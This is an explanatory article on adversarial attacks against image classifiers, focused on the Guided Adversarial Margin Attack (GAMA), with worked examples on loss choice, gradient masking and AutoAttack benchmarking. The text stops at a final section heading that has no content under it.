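# Guided adversarial attacks for testing and training robust models

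## What does an adversarial attack tell us about a defence?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. For example, adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a cat can make a classifier label it a truck, even though a person would hardly notice the change. An adversarial attack is a procedure for finding such inputs, and a defence is a way of building or training a model so that attacks fail more often. Researchers test defences by attacking them, so a weak attack makes a defence look more robust than it is.

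Guided attacks are designed to test a defence harder. A standard attack uses only the model's output on the altered image, while a guided attack also uses the output on the unaltered image to steer its search. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA) for testing models and Guided Adversarial Training (GAT) for making them more robust. Both build on earlier methods, and their value depends on what an attack can show about a defence.

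### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

A classifier gives every class a score and answers with the class that scores highest. Take an image $x$ that it correctly puts in class $y$. In the definition that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use, an adversarial example at $x$ is any valid image $z$ with

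$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad d(x,z) \leq \varepsilon,$$

where $g_k$ is the score of class $k$ and $d$ is a distance between images. The number ε is the perturbation budget. The usual distance is ℓ∞, the largest change to any single number in the image.

CIFAR-10, the most common test bed, consists of small colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes. Each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The standard budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker raise or lower all 3,072 numbers by up to 8 each, about 3% of the full range. The result usually looks like faint noise. Budgets differ between datasets, and some CIFAR-10 papers round 8/255 to 0.031, so two robustness figures are only comparable if the budgets match.

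Most of this work assumes a "white-box" attacker, who has the whole model, including its architecture and all its weights, and knows which defence its makers used. Few real attackers have this much access. Researchers assume it anyway because a defence that works only while its details stay secret is fragile. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), argue that any convincing evaluation should grant the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to query the model.

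The choice of budget is disputed. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard, defends the usual thresholds because the true label should stay the same within them, though it concedes that resistance to such small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the benchmark is unrealistically harsh, because simple detection algorithms spot images altered at 8/255 almost perfectly. This seems a fair point about deployment, at least against attackers who do not know about the detector, but it matters less for comparing two attacks under the same limit.

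### Two losses for the attacker to maximise

"The model is wrong" is a yes-or-no fact, and a search needs something smoother to climb. So the attacker picks a loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The network's raw scores, called logits, are $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The default loss is cross-entropy, the same quantity that ordinary training minimises:

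$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y .$$

The main alternative is the margin loss, the score of the best wrong class minus the score of the true class:

$$M = \max_{j \neq y} p_j - p_y .$$

Croce and Hein define the margin using logits, following Carlini and Wagner, while Sriramanan and colleagues use probabilities. In both versions, the margin is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded.

Cross-entropy has no such threshold. Suppose one altered image leaves the true class at 0.40 and two rivals at 0.30 each. The model is right, with a cross-entropy of 0.92 and a margin of −0.10. A second altered image leaves the true class at 0.45 and a single rival at 0.55. The model is wrong and the margin is +0.10, but the cross-entropy is lower, at 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would therefore rank the first image above the second, although only the second fools the model.

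### From one step to many

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the image. If the loss were linear, a change $\delta$ would raise it by $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g$ is the gradient. When no $\delta_i$ may exceed ε in size, the best attack moves every number by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, which raises the loss by $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Each term is tiny, but all 3,072 of them add to the loss. Real networks are not linear, and the approximation gets worse further from $x$. Carlini and Wagner point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that FGSM was designed to be fast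 rather than to find the best attack.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any number outside the allowed region to the nearest permitted value. (The method is called descent even though the attacker increases the loss, because this is equivalent to descending on the negative loss.) The example below shows one step for three of the 3,072 numbers, in levels out of 255, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2.

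| Original value | Current value | Gradient | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 127 | +0.30 | 129 | 128 |
| 200 | 195 | −0.004 | 193 | 193 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.90 | −1 | 0 |

The first number exceeds the budget, so the attack reduces it to 120 + 8. The second is within the budget. The third is too, but it is below 0, the lowest possible colour value, so the attack raises it to 0. A gradient of −0.004 moves its number as far as one of −0.90 because the step uses only the gradient's sign.

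PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget, because the loss surface has many local peaks and the starting point affects which one the search climbs. Restarts repeat the run from new random points, and the attack counts as a success if any run succeeds.

Testing with FGSM alone, without PGD's extra steps, can make an undefended model look somewhat robust. Sriramanan and colleagues tested a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, after ordinary training with no defence. It correctly classified 92.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, 16.0% under FGSM and none under seven-step PGD.

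### Why a failed attack proves so little

A successful attack produces an altered image that anyone can test on the model. A failed attack shows only that one search, from its particular starting points, found no adversarial example, so one may still exist.

An attacker cannot try every allowed change to an image. Even if the attacker used only whole pixel levels, each of the image's 3,072 numbers could take 17 values, and the number of candidate images would have about 3,780 digits. True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is intractable in general (NP-hard even for networks with a single layer). Papers instead report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack. This figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because it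 includes images that the attack failed to change successfully but that another allowed change would cause the model to misclassify.

Different attacks on the same trained network show how loose the bound can be. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) ran several attacks on a network trained with their own defence, TRADES. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack, their fixed ensemble of four attacks, on the same network. The network classifies 84.92% of unaltered images correctly.

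| Attack (ε = 0.031) | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | 81.58% | Zhang and colleagues |
| DeepFool | 61.38% | Zhang and colleagues |
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.61% | Zhang and colleagues |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 56.43% | Zhang and colleagues |
| AutoAttack | 53.08% | Croce and Hein |

Running the same attack for longer is a poor substitute for using a better one. The rows all test the same model. Fifty times as many PGD steps lowered its measured accuracy by less than 0.2 points, while a different set of attacks lowered it by more than 3.

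Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst case. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. The conjecture has roughly held for their own CIFAR-10 model, which had a published robust accuracy of 47.04%. Croce and Hein reduced this to 44.75% with a form of PGD that maximises the same cross-entropy loss but adjusts its own step size, and to 44.04% with the full AutoAttack suite. The three-point drop is small, but the top three entries on an early RobustBench leaderboard were only two points apart. Robust accuracy falls by tens of points for some other defences, often because of gradient masking, in which the defence makes gradients uninformative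 without removing the adversarial examples.

Certified methods instead prove, image by image, that no allowed change can alter the model's answer. The share of images with a proof is therefore a lower bound on robustness, though often a very loose one. For one model of the MNIST handwritten digits, Croce and Hein report a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy under attack of 93.96%, so the true figure lies within a range of 0.64 percentage points.

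Upper and lower bounds this close together are rare, and most models have only an upper bound. Careful procedure helps only up to a point. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues, includes a checklist of common evaluation flaws but warns that completely ineffective defences probably exist that satisfy every item on it.

### The same problem inside training

Attacks are also an ingredient of the most successful defences. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem:

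$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right].$$

The inner maximisation is an attack that finds the change $\delta$ that most increases the loss on each training image. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that loss. A small inner maximum for every image would guarantee that no allowed change can do much harm. But the developer can only approximate this maximum, using the same attacks, which can miss the same harmful changes. If the attack is weak, the loss it finds is too small, and training has nothing to correct.

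Stronger attacks take more computation. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, which makes multi-step training slow. According to Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training. Single-step training uses only one gradient step per image, so it depends heavily on that step pointing in the right direction.

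TRADES is multi-step training with a different objective. Zhang and colleagues split the errors a model makes under attack into two groups: images it gets wrong even when nobody has altered them, and images it gets right that lie within the budget of a decision boundary. The loss has a term for each:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E} \left[ L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L(f(x), f(x')) \right].$$

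The first term penalises wrong answers on clean images. The second, which doesn't use the true label, penalises any difference between the model's outputs on the clean and attacked images. The weight $1/\lambda$ on the second term sets the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. At a weight of 1, their large CIFAR-10 network scored 88.64% on clean images and 49.14% under 20-step PGD, and at a weight of 6, the usual choice, it scored 84.92% and 56.61%. TRADES uses the difference between clean and attacked outputs both to generate attacks and to train the model, and guided attacks also build on this difference.

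### AutoAttack, the common yardstick

With every paper free to choose its own attack, authors could report flattering numbers without meaning to. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test that needs no tuning, and Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less is More?*, describe it as widely recognised as a standard. The current standard version has four parts:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that starts at twice the budget and halves when progress stalls.
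- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search on a rescaled margin loss that does not depend on the overall size of the logits. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that carries the image into a chosen wrong class, again for nine classes.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, watches the scores and stops after 5,000 queries.

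The four attacks run in sequence, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed, and the model counts as robust on an image only if all four fail. The ensemble is slightly stronger than its best single attack. On the Mądry model, accuracy is 44.28% under targeted APGD-DLR alone and 44.04% under the ensemble.

AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. RobustBench has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. For one model on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, that figure is 42.25%, compared with 44.78% under AutoAttack.

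The ensemble also switched to targeted versions of APGD-DLR and FAB in August 2020, according to the project's own notes, which Ecosyste.ms' *AutoAttack* page reproduces. Papers from that year may therefore contain AutoAttack figures from the earlier ensemble, which may not match today's leaderboard. The size of the difference depends on the model. In Croce and Hein's comparison, replacing the untargeted APGD-DLR with the targeted version lowers accuracy from 54.04% to 53.10% on the TRADES network, but from 48.41% to 35.93% on a defence by Kim and Wang, although the other three attacks would have made up part of that second difference. Sriramanan and colleagues report 53.18% for the TRADES network under AutoAttack, while Croce and Hein report 53.08%. An older version of AutoAttack or random variation between runs could explain this gap, so a difference of a tenth of a point between two such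 tables is no evidence that one attack is stronger.

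## Why does a standard attack miss adversarial examples that exist?

PGD with 1,000 steps found no adversarial example against the TRADES network on at least 3% of test images, although one existed within the budget. The cause may be the loss, the model or how the attack was run, and each needs a different fix.

### The first step heads for the wrong class

An image in a ten-class dataset has nine wrong classes, and the boundary of one may lie inside the budget while the boundary of another lies just outside it. Sriramanan and colleagues sketch an attack whose initial gradient points towards a class they call C2. The attack follows that gradient to the edge of the allowed region and gets stuck there, with the image still correctly classified, although it could have reached a third class, C3.

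A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose the attacker can set a single number δ anywhere from −1 to 1, and the true class's logit exceeds class B's by 2 − 1.5δ and class C's by 3 + 3.5δ.

| δ | Lead over B | Lead over C | Cross-entropy | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.99 | C (wrong) |
| 0 (start) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.17 | right |
| +1 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.48 | right |

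The only adversarial examples are at the left end. But B is the closer rival at the start, and cross-entropy rises very slightly to the right. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it takes a full step to the right even though the slope is small. The slope gets steeper from there, and the attack ends at +1 and fails. An attack using the margin loss fails in the same way, because at δ = 0 that loss depends only on the true class and B.

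A random start can help. In this example, an attack using cross-entropy moves left from any start below about −0.03, so a few restarts would almost certainly find the adversarial example. A real image has far more values to adjust, and Sriramanan and colleagues note that random noise helps only over many restarts, which makes the attack computationally demanding.

Another remedy is to target each wrong class in turn, as AutoAttack does, but this takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) found in *Imbalanced Gradients* that adding targets to APGD-DLR lowered the accuracy of the Feature Scattering defence from 51.82% to 37.29%, though the targeted attack used about ten times as many steps. Guided attacks are designed to get a similar benefit from a single run.

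### Cross-entropy saturates

The gradient of cross-entropy has one term for the true class and one for each rival:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i .$$

When the model is very confident, $p_y$ is close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0, and the whole gradient is tiny. PGD doesn't use the gradient's size, so a tiny gradient is a problem only because computers round numbers.

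Suppose the true class's logit leads its only serious rival by 20. The rival's probability is about $e^{-20}$, or 2 × 10⁻⁹, and $p_y$ falls short of 1 by the same amount. Neural networks usually run on 32-bit numbers, and the largest 32-bit number below 1 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ away from it. The computer therefore rounds $p_y$ to exactly 1, so $p_y - 1$ becomes zero. This removes the true-class term from the gradient, and the attack steps in a direction that depends only on the rival's score. The rival's term stays nonzero because 32-bit numbers are spaced much more closely near zero. If the lead exceeds about 100, that term also rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero, and the attack doesn't change the image.

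A model can get into this state without becoming more robust. Multiplying all its logits by 10 changes none of its answers but makes every lead ten times larger. Croce and Hein divided the logits of a published CIFAR-10 defence by 10, 100 and 1,000. At the original scale, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and 100 steps of PGD were ineffective. Rescaling the logits alone made the same attack's assessment of robustness much more accurate.

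An attacker can also rescale the logits at every step. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides them by the current lead, treated as a constant, and multiplies by a chosen number $t$, so that the lead always equals $t$. The paper bounds the relative error in the most important part of the gradient by dividing $2^{-23}$, its limit on the rounding error for 32-bit numbers, by the size of that part. With two classes and a logit difference whose gradient has size 1, a lead of 20 means the error could be about 58 times as large as that part of the gradient. Rescaling the lead to 1 reduces the bound to less than 0.00001. These are worst cases, and the actual errors may be much smaller.

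Switching to the margin loss also avoids saturation, provided that the margin uses logits. Its gradient is $\nabla_x z_{\max} - \nabla_x z_y$, where $z_{\max}$ is the highest wrong-class logit, and neither term shrinks as the model becomes more confident. A margin in probabilities, which GAMA uses, doesn't have this protection. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, show that its gradient equals

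$$p_y \,\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} + p_{\max} \,\nabla_x \log p_{\max},$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the highest wrong-class probability. When $p_y$ is almost 1 and $p_{\max}$ almost 0, only the cross-entropy gradient is left, and it has already saturated.

Cross-entropy still tends to be the weaker loss on recent models, though usually by much less than in the extreme cases. Xie and colleagues ran PGD with several losses on 29 highly ranked models from the RobustBench leaderboard. On the top CIFAR-10 model, accuracy under attack was 73.98% with cross-entropy and 71.94% with the logit margin. The difference was about 2 points for six of the ten CIFAR-10 models and 5.4 points for one. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, cross-entropy was very slightly stronger for three of the eleven models. Rounding is probably not the main reason for these differences. Xie and colleagues point out that cross-entropy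 pushes up the scores of all the rival classes at once, in proportion to their probabilities, which makes it hard to concentrate on any one of them.

### Imbalanced gradients

The logit margin can mislead an attack even when there is only one rival class and no rounding error. An attacker can increase $z_{\max} - z_y$ by raising the rival's score or lowering the true class's score. Ma and colleagues call the gradients imbalanced when one term dominates the other and pushes the attack in a poor direction.

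They illustrate this with one input number, two classes and a budget of 2 in either direction. Suppose that moving right from the start lowers the true class's score by 2 per unit and the rival's by 0.5. The rival's margin over the true class rises by 1.5 per unit, so the attack goes right. But the true class's score stays above the rival's all the way to +2, so the model is still correct. Moving left raises the rival's score, slowly at first, until it overtakes the true class's score before −2. At the start, the gradient of the rival's score points left, but the larger gradient of the true class's score outweighs it.

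To test for this, Ma and colleagues built an attack called margin decomposition. It spends its first 20 steps on one of the two terms alone, switching terms between restarts, and the remaining 80 on the full margin. They compared it with PGD on CIFAR-10 defences:

| Defence | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.05% | 45.07% |
| Feature Scattering | 69.35% | 42.16% |
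| Bilateral Adversarial Training | 61.20% | 39.39% |
| TRADES | 54.98% | 52.74% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.70% |

The first three defences all use label smoothing, which trains a model to give the wrong classes some probability, spread evenly among them. Ma and colleagues suspected that this flattens the wrong classes' scores and shrinks their gradients, so they trained the same network with and without it. With no other defence, label smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.86%, but accuracy under margin decomposition, a stronger attack, stayed at 0%. With adversarial training, it raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, while accuracy under margin decomposition fell slightly, from 44.70% to 44.54%. This is good evidence that label smoothing can make a model look more robust without actually improving its robustness.

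On 1,000 images, even PGD with 100 restarts of 400 steps each lowered the accuracy of Adversarial Interpolation only from 72.48% to 70.70%. The gradient seems to point in a misleading direction across so much of the allowed region that random starts rarely avoid it.

### Gradient masking

Some defences leave the attacker without a useful gradient for any loss. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways in which a defence's design can do this:

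- **Shattered gradients** come from an operation with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that on a ten-level scale 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising 0.66 to 0.69 gives the same row, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from randomness. One defence randomly resizes and pads each image before classifying it, and a gradient for one random choice may be a poor guide to the next.
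- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations. PixelDefend first uses an image-generating model to turn the input into a more probable image, and the gradient has to pass back through every stage of that process.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had to change how they computed the gradient in each case. For thermometer encoding, they used the real encoding to compute the model's answer but replaced it with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. The encoding's designers had combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 using their own attack. The new attack reduced this to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training without the encoding. The encoding had made the model less robust, probably because training used the weaker attack and so never corrected the errors that attack missed.

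An attack on the random-resizing defense averaged the gradient over many random choices at each step. It reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0%, from the 32.8% that the defense's designers had measured. PixelDefend's claimed accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% once the attack used an approximate gradient for the image-cleaning stage.

A model can also learn to mask its gradients without any unusual components. In single-step training, the model can reduce its training loss by distorting the loss surface so that the attack's one step misses nearby adversarial examples. In the worst cases, robustness to stronger attacks suddenly collapses during training, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Sriramanan and colleagues plotted the margin loss around images for a network trained on FGSM examples. The surface was smoother when they added their relaxation term, which measures how far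 the output is from the output on the clean image.

Masking often leaves signs. For example, a one-step attack can beat a multi-step one, or an attack with no limit on its changes can still fail on some images. Imbalanced gradients don't leave these signs. Ma and colleagues ran the usual checks on four of the most imbalanced defences they studied. On one of these, Adversarial Interpolation, PGD succeeded more often than FGSM (27.52% against 23.06%), and it always succeeded with an unlimited budget. Testing 100,000 random points around each of 1,000 images on which PGD had failed also turned up no adversarial examples. The defence passed all of these checks, even though PGD had overestimated its robustness by at least 28 points.

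### A badly run attack

A sound attack can miss an adversarial example because its settings are poor. Suppose a random start sets a colour value 8 levels below the original, and the adversarial example has it 8 levels above. The attack has to move the value by 16 levels, but five steps of 2 levels cover only 10. Steps of 16 levels are too large, because they move every colour value from one edge of the budget to the other and never test anything in between.

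Croce and Hein compared fixed step sizes with their self-adjusting version of PGD on 43 models. The most reliable fixed-step version left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the logit margin. Adjusting the step automatically lowered these averages to 54.00% and 49.46%. Changing the loss thus lowered robust accuracy by more than 4 points, while improving the step size lowered it by about one. On a particular model, a bad step size can weaken the attack more than it does on average. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) tested an attack that doesn't use gradient descent and needs no careful choice of step size. The resulting robust accuracies were similar to PGD's or significantly lower.

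A standard attack can miss adversarial examples by stopping too early, and its average loss may not show this. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images. One network had ordinary training and the other two had adversarial training, with perturbation budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, where the full brightness range is 1. The average loss levelled off within 20 steps for all three. Most of the ordinary network's errors appeared after a single step, but those of the network trained at 0.1 were spread over many steps, so a much shorter attack would have missed some vulnerable images.

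A flat loss curve shows only that this run has stopped making progress, and Durgule did not run a stronger attack that could have found examples PGD missed. The first gradients also did not reliably predict later ones. Early in the attack on the network trained at 0.2, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.198 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), compared with 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1.

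Durgule mainly argues that loss curves reveal little about robustness, because the two adversarially trained networks had similar curves but very different robust accuracies, 8.35% and 68.24%. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, while the accuracies are for a budget of 0.2. At 0.1, the two networks scored 72.98% and 75.26%, so one would expect roughly similar curves.

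### What a better loss can repair

A better loss or starting direction can help with the wrong-class problem, saturation and imbalanced gradients, because in all three the model still contains useful gradient information that the attack loses or uses badly. It can sometimes also make up for too few restarts, since an attack with well-aimed runs needs fewer of them, but it can't fix an attack whose steps are too few or too small to cross the allowed region.

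An attacker usually has to redesign the attack to overcome gradient masking. The gradient of every loss passes through the same network, so changing the loss doesn't help if a component blocks or scrambles that gradient. The attacker has to replace the component, average over its randomness, or use a method that doesn't need gradients. Masking learned in training is a partial exception. In that case the gradient exists but the loss surface is badly shaped, so a smoother loss may help the attack succeed.

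## How does a guided attack work?

GAMA is PGD on the margin loss plus a term that grows as the model's output on the altered image moves away, in any direction, from its output on the clean image. This term usually dominates the early steps and is gone after a quarter of the run.

Let $p(x)$ be the list of class probabilities for the clean image $x$, and $p(\tilde x)$ the list for the altered image $\tilde x$. At every step, the attack that Sriramanan and colleagues designed tries to increase

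$$L = \max_{j \neq y} p_j(\tilde x) - p_y(\tilde x) + \lambda \sum_i \left(p_i(\tilde x) - p_i(x)\right)^2 .$$

The first two terms are the margin loss in probabilities. The sum is the relaxation term, the squared distance between the two outputs, and λ is its weight. The margin lies between −1 and 1, while the squared distance can approach 2. λ starts at 50, so the weighted term can approach 100, and the margin has little influence unless the two outputs are nearly the same.

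The signs are easy to get wrong. Two of the NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Sriramanan and colleagues noticed that the margin in the submitted equation had the opposite sign, so maximising it would have made the model more confident in the right answer. The equation above is the published version. Anyone using software that minimises by default should flip the sign of the whole loss, not just one term.

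### Running the attack

For CIFAR-10, Sriramanan and colleagues use 100 steps with these settings:

1. Run the clean image through the network once and store $p(x)$.
2. Pick a random corner of the budget: for each of the image's 3,072 numbers, either add or subtract the full ε, with equal probability.
3. Set λ to 50 and the step size to 2ε.
4. Compute $L$ and its gradient with respect to the image, and move every number by the step size in the direction of its gradient's sign.
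5. Clip every change to the range from −ε to ε, then clip every number to the valid colour range.
6. Lower λ by 2, stopping at 0. At steps 60 and 85, divide the step size by 10.
7. Go back to item 4 until the attack has taken 100 steps.

The network should be in evaluation mode, so that the other images in a batch don't affect an image's output. The stored output $p(x)$ is a constant, so the guidance adds one forward pass per image to the 100 steps. Sriramanan and colleagues report that one run over the CIFAR-10 test set takes about five minutes for a ResNet-18 on a workstation with V100 graphics processors.

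The published algorithm returns the image from the last step. An evaluator can also keep any earlier image that fooled the model, since they all lie within the same budget.

The schedule divides the run into four stretches. The step sizes below are in colour levels out of 255, for a budget of 8.

| Steps | λ | Step size | Loss in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 50 falling to 2 | 16 levels | margin and relaxation |
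| 26–60 | 0 | 16 levels | margin |
| 61–85 | 0 | 1.6 levels | margin |
| 86–100 | 0 | 0.16 levels | margin |

A step of 2ε is as wide as the whole allowed range, so for the first 60 steps the attack jumps from corner to corner of the budget (except where an edge lies outside the valid colours). These large steps let the attack explore, and the later, smaller ones refine the result. If the step size stayed this large throughout, it would be a flaw. Sriramanan and colleagues observed that the loss tends to oscillate until the first cut in step size, and they found this exploration important for producing strong adversarial examples near the end.

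They give two reasons for starting at a corner. First, a corner changes each number by 8 levels, while uniform noise would change each by 4 on average, and they say this greater distance from the clean image makes the first gradients more reliable. Second, a signed gradient step also points towards a corner, so choosing corners at random covers all such directions evenly. Starting at a corner also helps the guidance itself, because the output there usually differs from the clean output already, so the relaxation term is not zero when the attack begins.

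These settings vary with the dataset and the number of steps. For the MNIST digits, the budget is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the loss surfaces of robust models are more complex. Sriramanan and colleagues therefore start λ at 5 and fade it over 50 steps. They start the step size at ε and cut it tenfold at steps 50 and 75. For attacks with only ten steps, they keep λ constant. On the CIFAR-10 TRADES network, they found the attack's strength was stable over a wide range of starting values for λ.

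### Which class the relaxation term favours

The relaxation term contains no label and names no target class. To see where it sends the attack, take its gradient. Since $p(x)$ is constant, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{\tilde x} \sum_i \left(p_i(\tilde x) - p_i(x)\right)^2 = 2 \sum_i \left(p_i(\tilde x) - p_i(x)\right) \nabla_{\tilde x}\, p_i(\tilde x).$$

In the gradient of the relaxation term, each class contributes the gradient of its own probability, weighted by twice the change in that probability since the clean image. The weight is positive if the probability has risen and negative if it has fallen, so the term pushes each probability further in the direction it has already moved. The margin loss always gives the true class a weight of −1, the strongest rival +1 and every other class 0. At λ = 50, the relaxation term gives a class a weight of ±1, as large as the margin loss's nonzero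 weights, once that class's probability has changed by one percentage point.

Here is an invented case with three classes, in which class 1 is the right answer.

| | Class 1 (true) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, clean image | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Probability, random start | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Change | −0.10 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Weight from the margin | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Weight from the relaxation term (100 × change) | −10 | +1 | +9 |
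| Total weight | −11 | +2 | +9 |

Class 2 has the second-highest probability both before and after the noise, so an attack that used only the margin would push towards class 2. But the noise barely changed class 2's probability and doubled class 3's, so the guided attack starts by pushing mostly towards class 3. The random start takes little compute and helps identify which class to push towards, since a class whose probability jumps under random noise may be one that a deliberate change can raise a lot.

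Probabilities always add up to 1, so raising one lowers others, and the weights in the table don't translate directly into a push on each class's score. The conversion is short. If the weights on the probabilities are $w_i$, the weight on the gradient of class $i$'s logit is $p_i (w_i - \bar w)$, where $\bar w = \sum_k p_k w_k$. Applied at the random start, with cross-entropy for comparison, this gives:

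| Loss | Class 1 (true) | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.40 | +0.22 | +0.18 |
| Margin in probabilities | −0.37 | +0.30 | +0.07 |
| GAMA, λ = 50 | −3.88 | +1.44 | +2.44 |

Only the proportions within a row affect PGD. GAMA still favours class 3, but by a factor of 1.7 rather than the 4.5 implied by the previous table. This example also partly answers a reviewer who asked why the relaxation term should be better than cross-entropy, which also takes account of all the classes. Cross-entropy weights each rival by its current probability. The relaxation term also takes account of how much that probability has changed, and in this example this changes which class comes first.

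This helps only if class 3 has become the strongest rival by the time the relaxation term is gone. Suppose that after ten steps the output is (0.45, 0.20, 0.35) and λ has fallen to 30. Class 3 is now the strongest rival, so the margin loss gives it the weight of +1 that class 2 had before. Both parts of the loss then push towards class 3, and the attack continues in that direction after the relaxation term is gone. If class 3 had only reached 0.24 by step 25, with class 2 at 0.26, the attack would have reverted to class 2 and the detour would have gained little.

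Sriramanan and colleagues compare the effect to momentum, a standard technique in which an optimiser averages its recent gradients so that no single odd gradient misdirects it. The relaxation term uses the current distance from the clean output instead of stored past gradients. That distance reflects the combined effect of all earlier steps. They say this makes the attack less sensitive to chance features of the surface around any one point.

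### When the guidance points the wrong way

The relaxation term amplifies changes that have already happened, so it can amplify a mistake. In the earlier one-number example, adversarial examples of class C lay only at the left end of the allowed range, and an attack that started in the middle went right, towards class B. GAMA starts at one of the two ends. If it starts at the left end, it already has an adversarial example. If it starts at the right end, class B's probability has already risen by 0.26, the relaxation term pushes it up further, and the attack never leaves that end. A single run therefore fails half the time, and only a restart helps.

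An example with a single number exaggerates the effect of the random start, because the start determines the only direction available. In an image with 3,072 numbers, the noise has much less influence on the direction. The example still shows that the guidance depends on the noise, or the first few steps, having changed the model's output for a useful class more than for a useless one.

The random start can also make the model more confident in the right answer. Suppose the noise changes the output from (0.70, 0.21, 0.09) to (0.75, 0.18, 0.07). The relaxation weights are then (+5, −3, −2) and the totals (+4, −2, −2), so the attack's first step raises the probability of the true class. Moving toward the true class usually adds little to the relaxation term. Here, even certainty in the true class would put the squared distance from the clean output at only 0.14, compared with 1.12 for certainty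 in class 2 and 1.36 for class 3. An attack that climbs step by step may not reach the larger values at the wrong classes from where it starts, but λ is zero after 25 steps, and the attack then has 75 steps on the plain margin to recover.

The relaxation term doesn't fix saturation because its gradient, like the probability margin's, passes through the class probabilities. If the model is almost certain about both the clean image and the noisy one, the probability changes used as weights are also close to zero.

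### Why the term fades out

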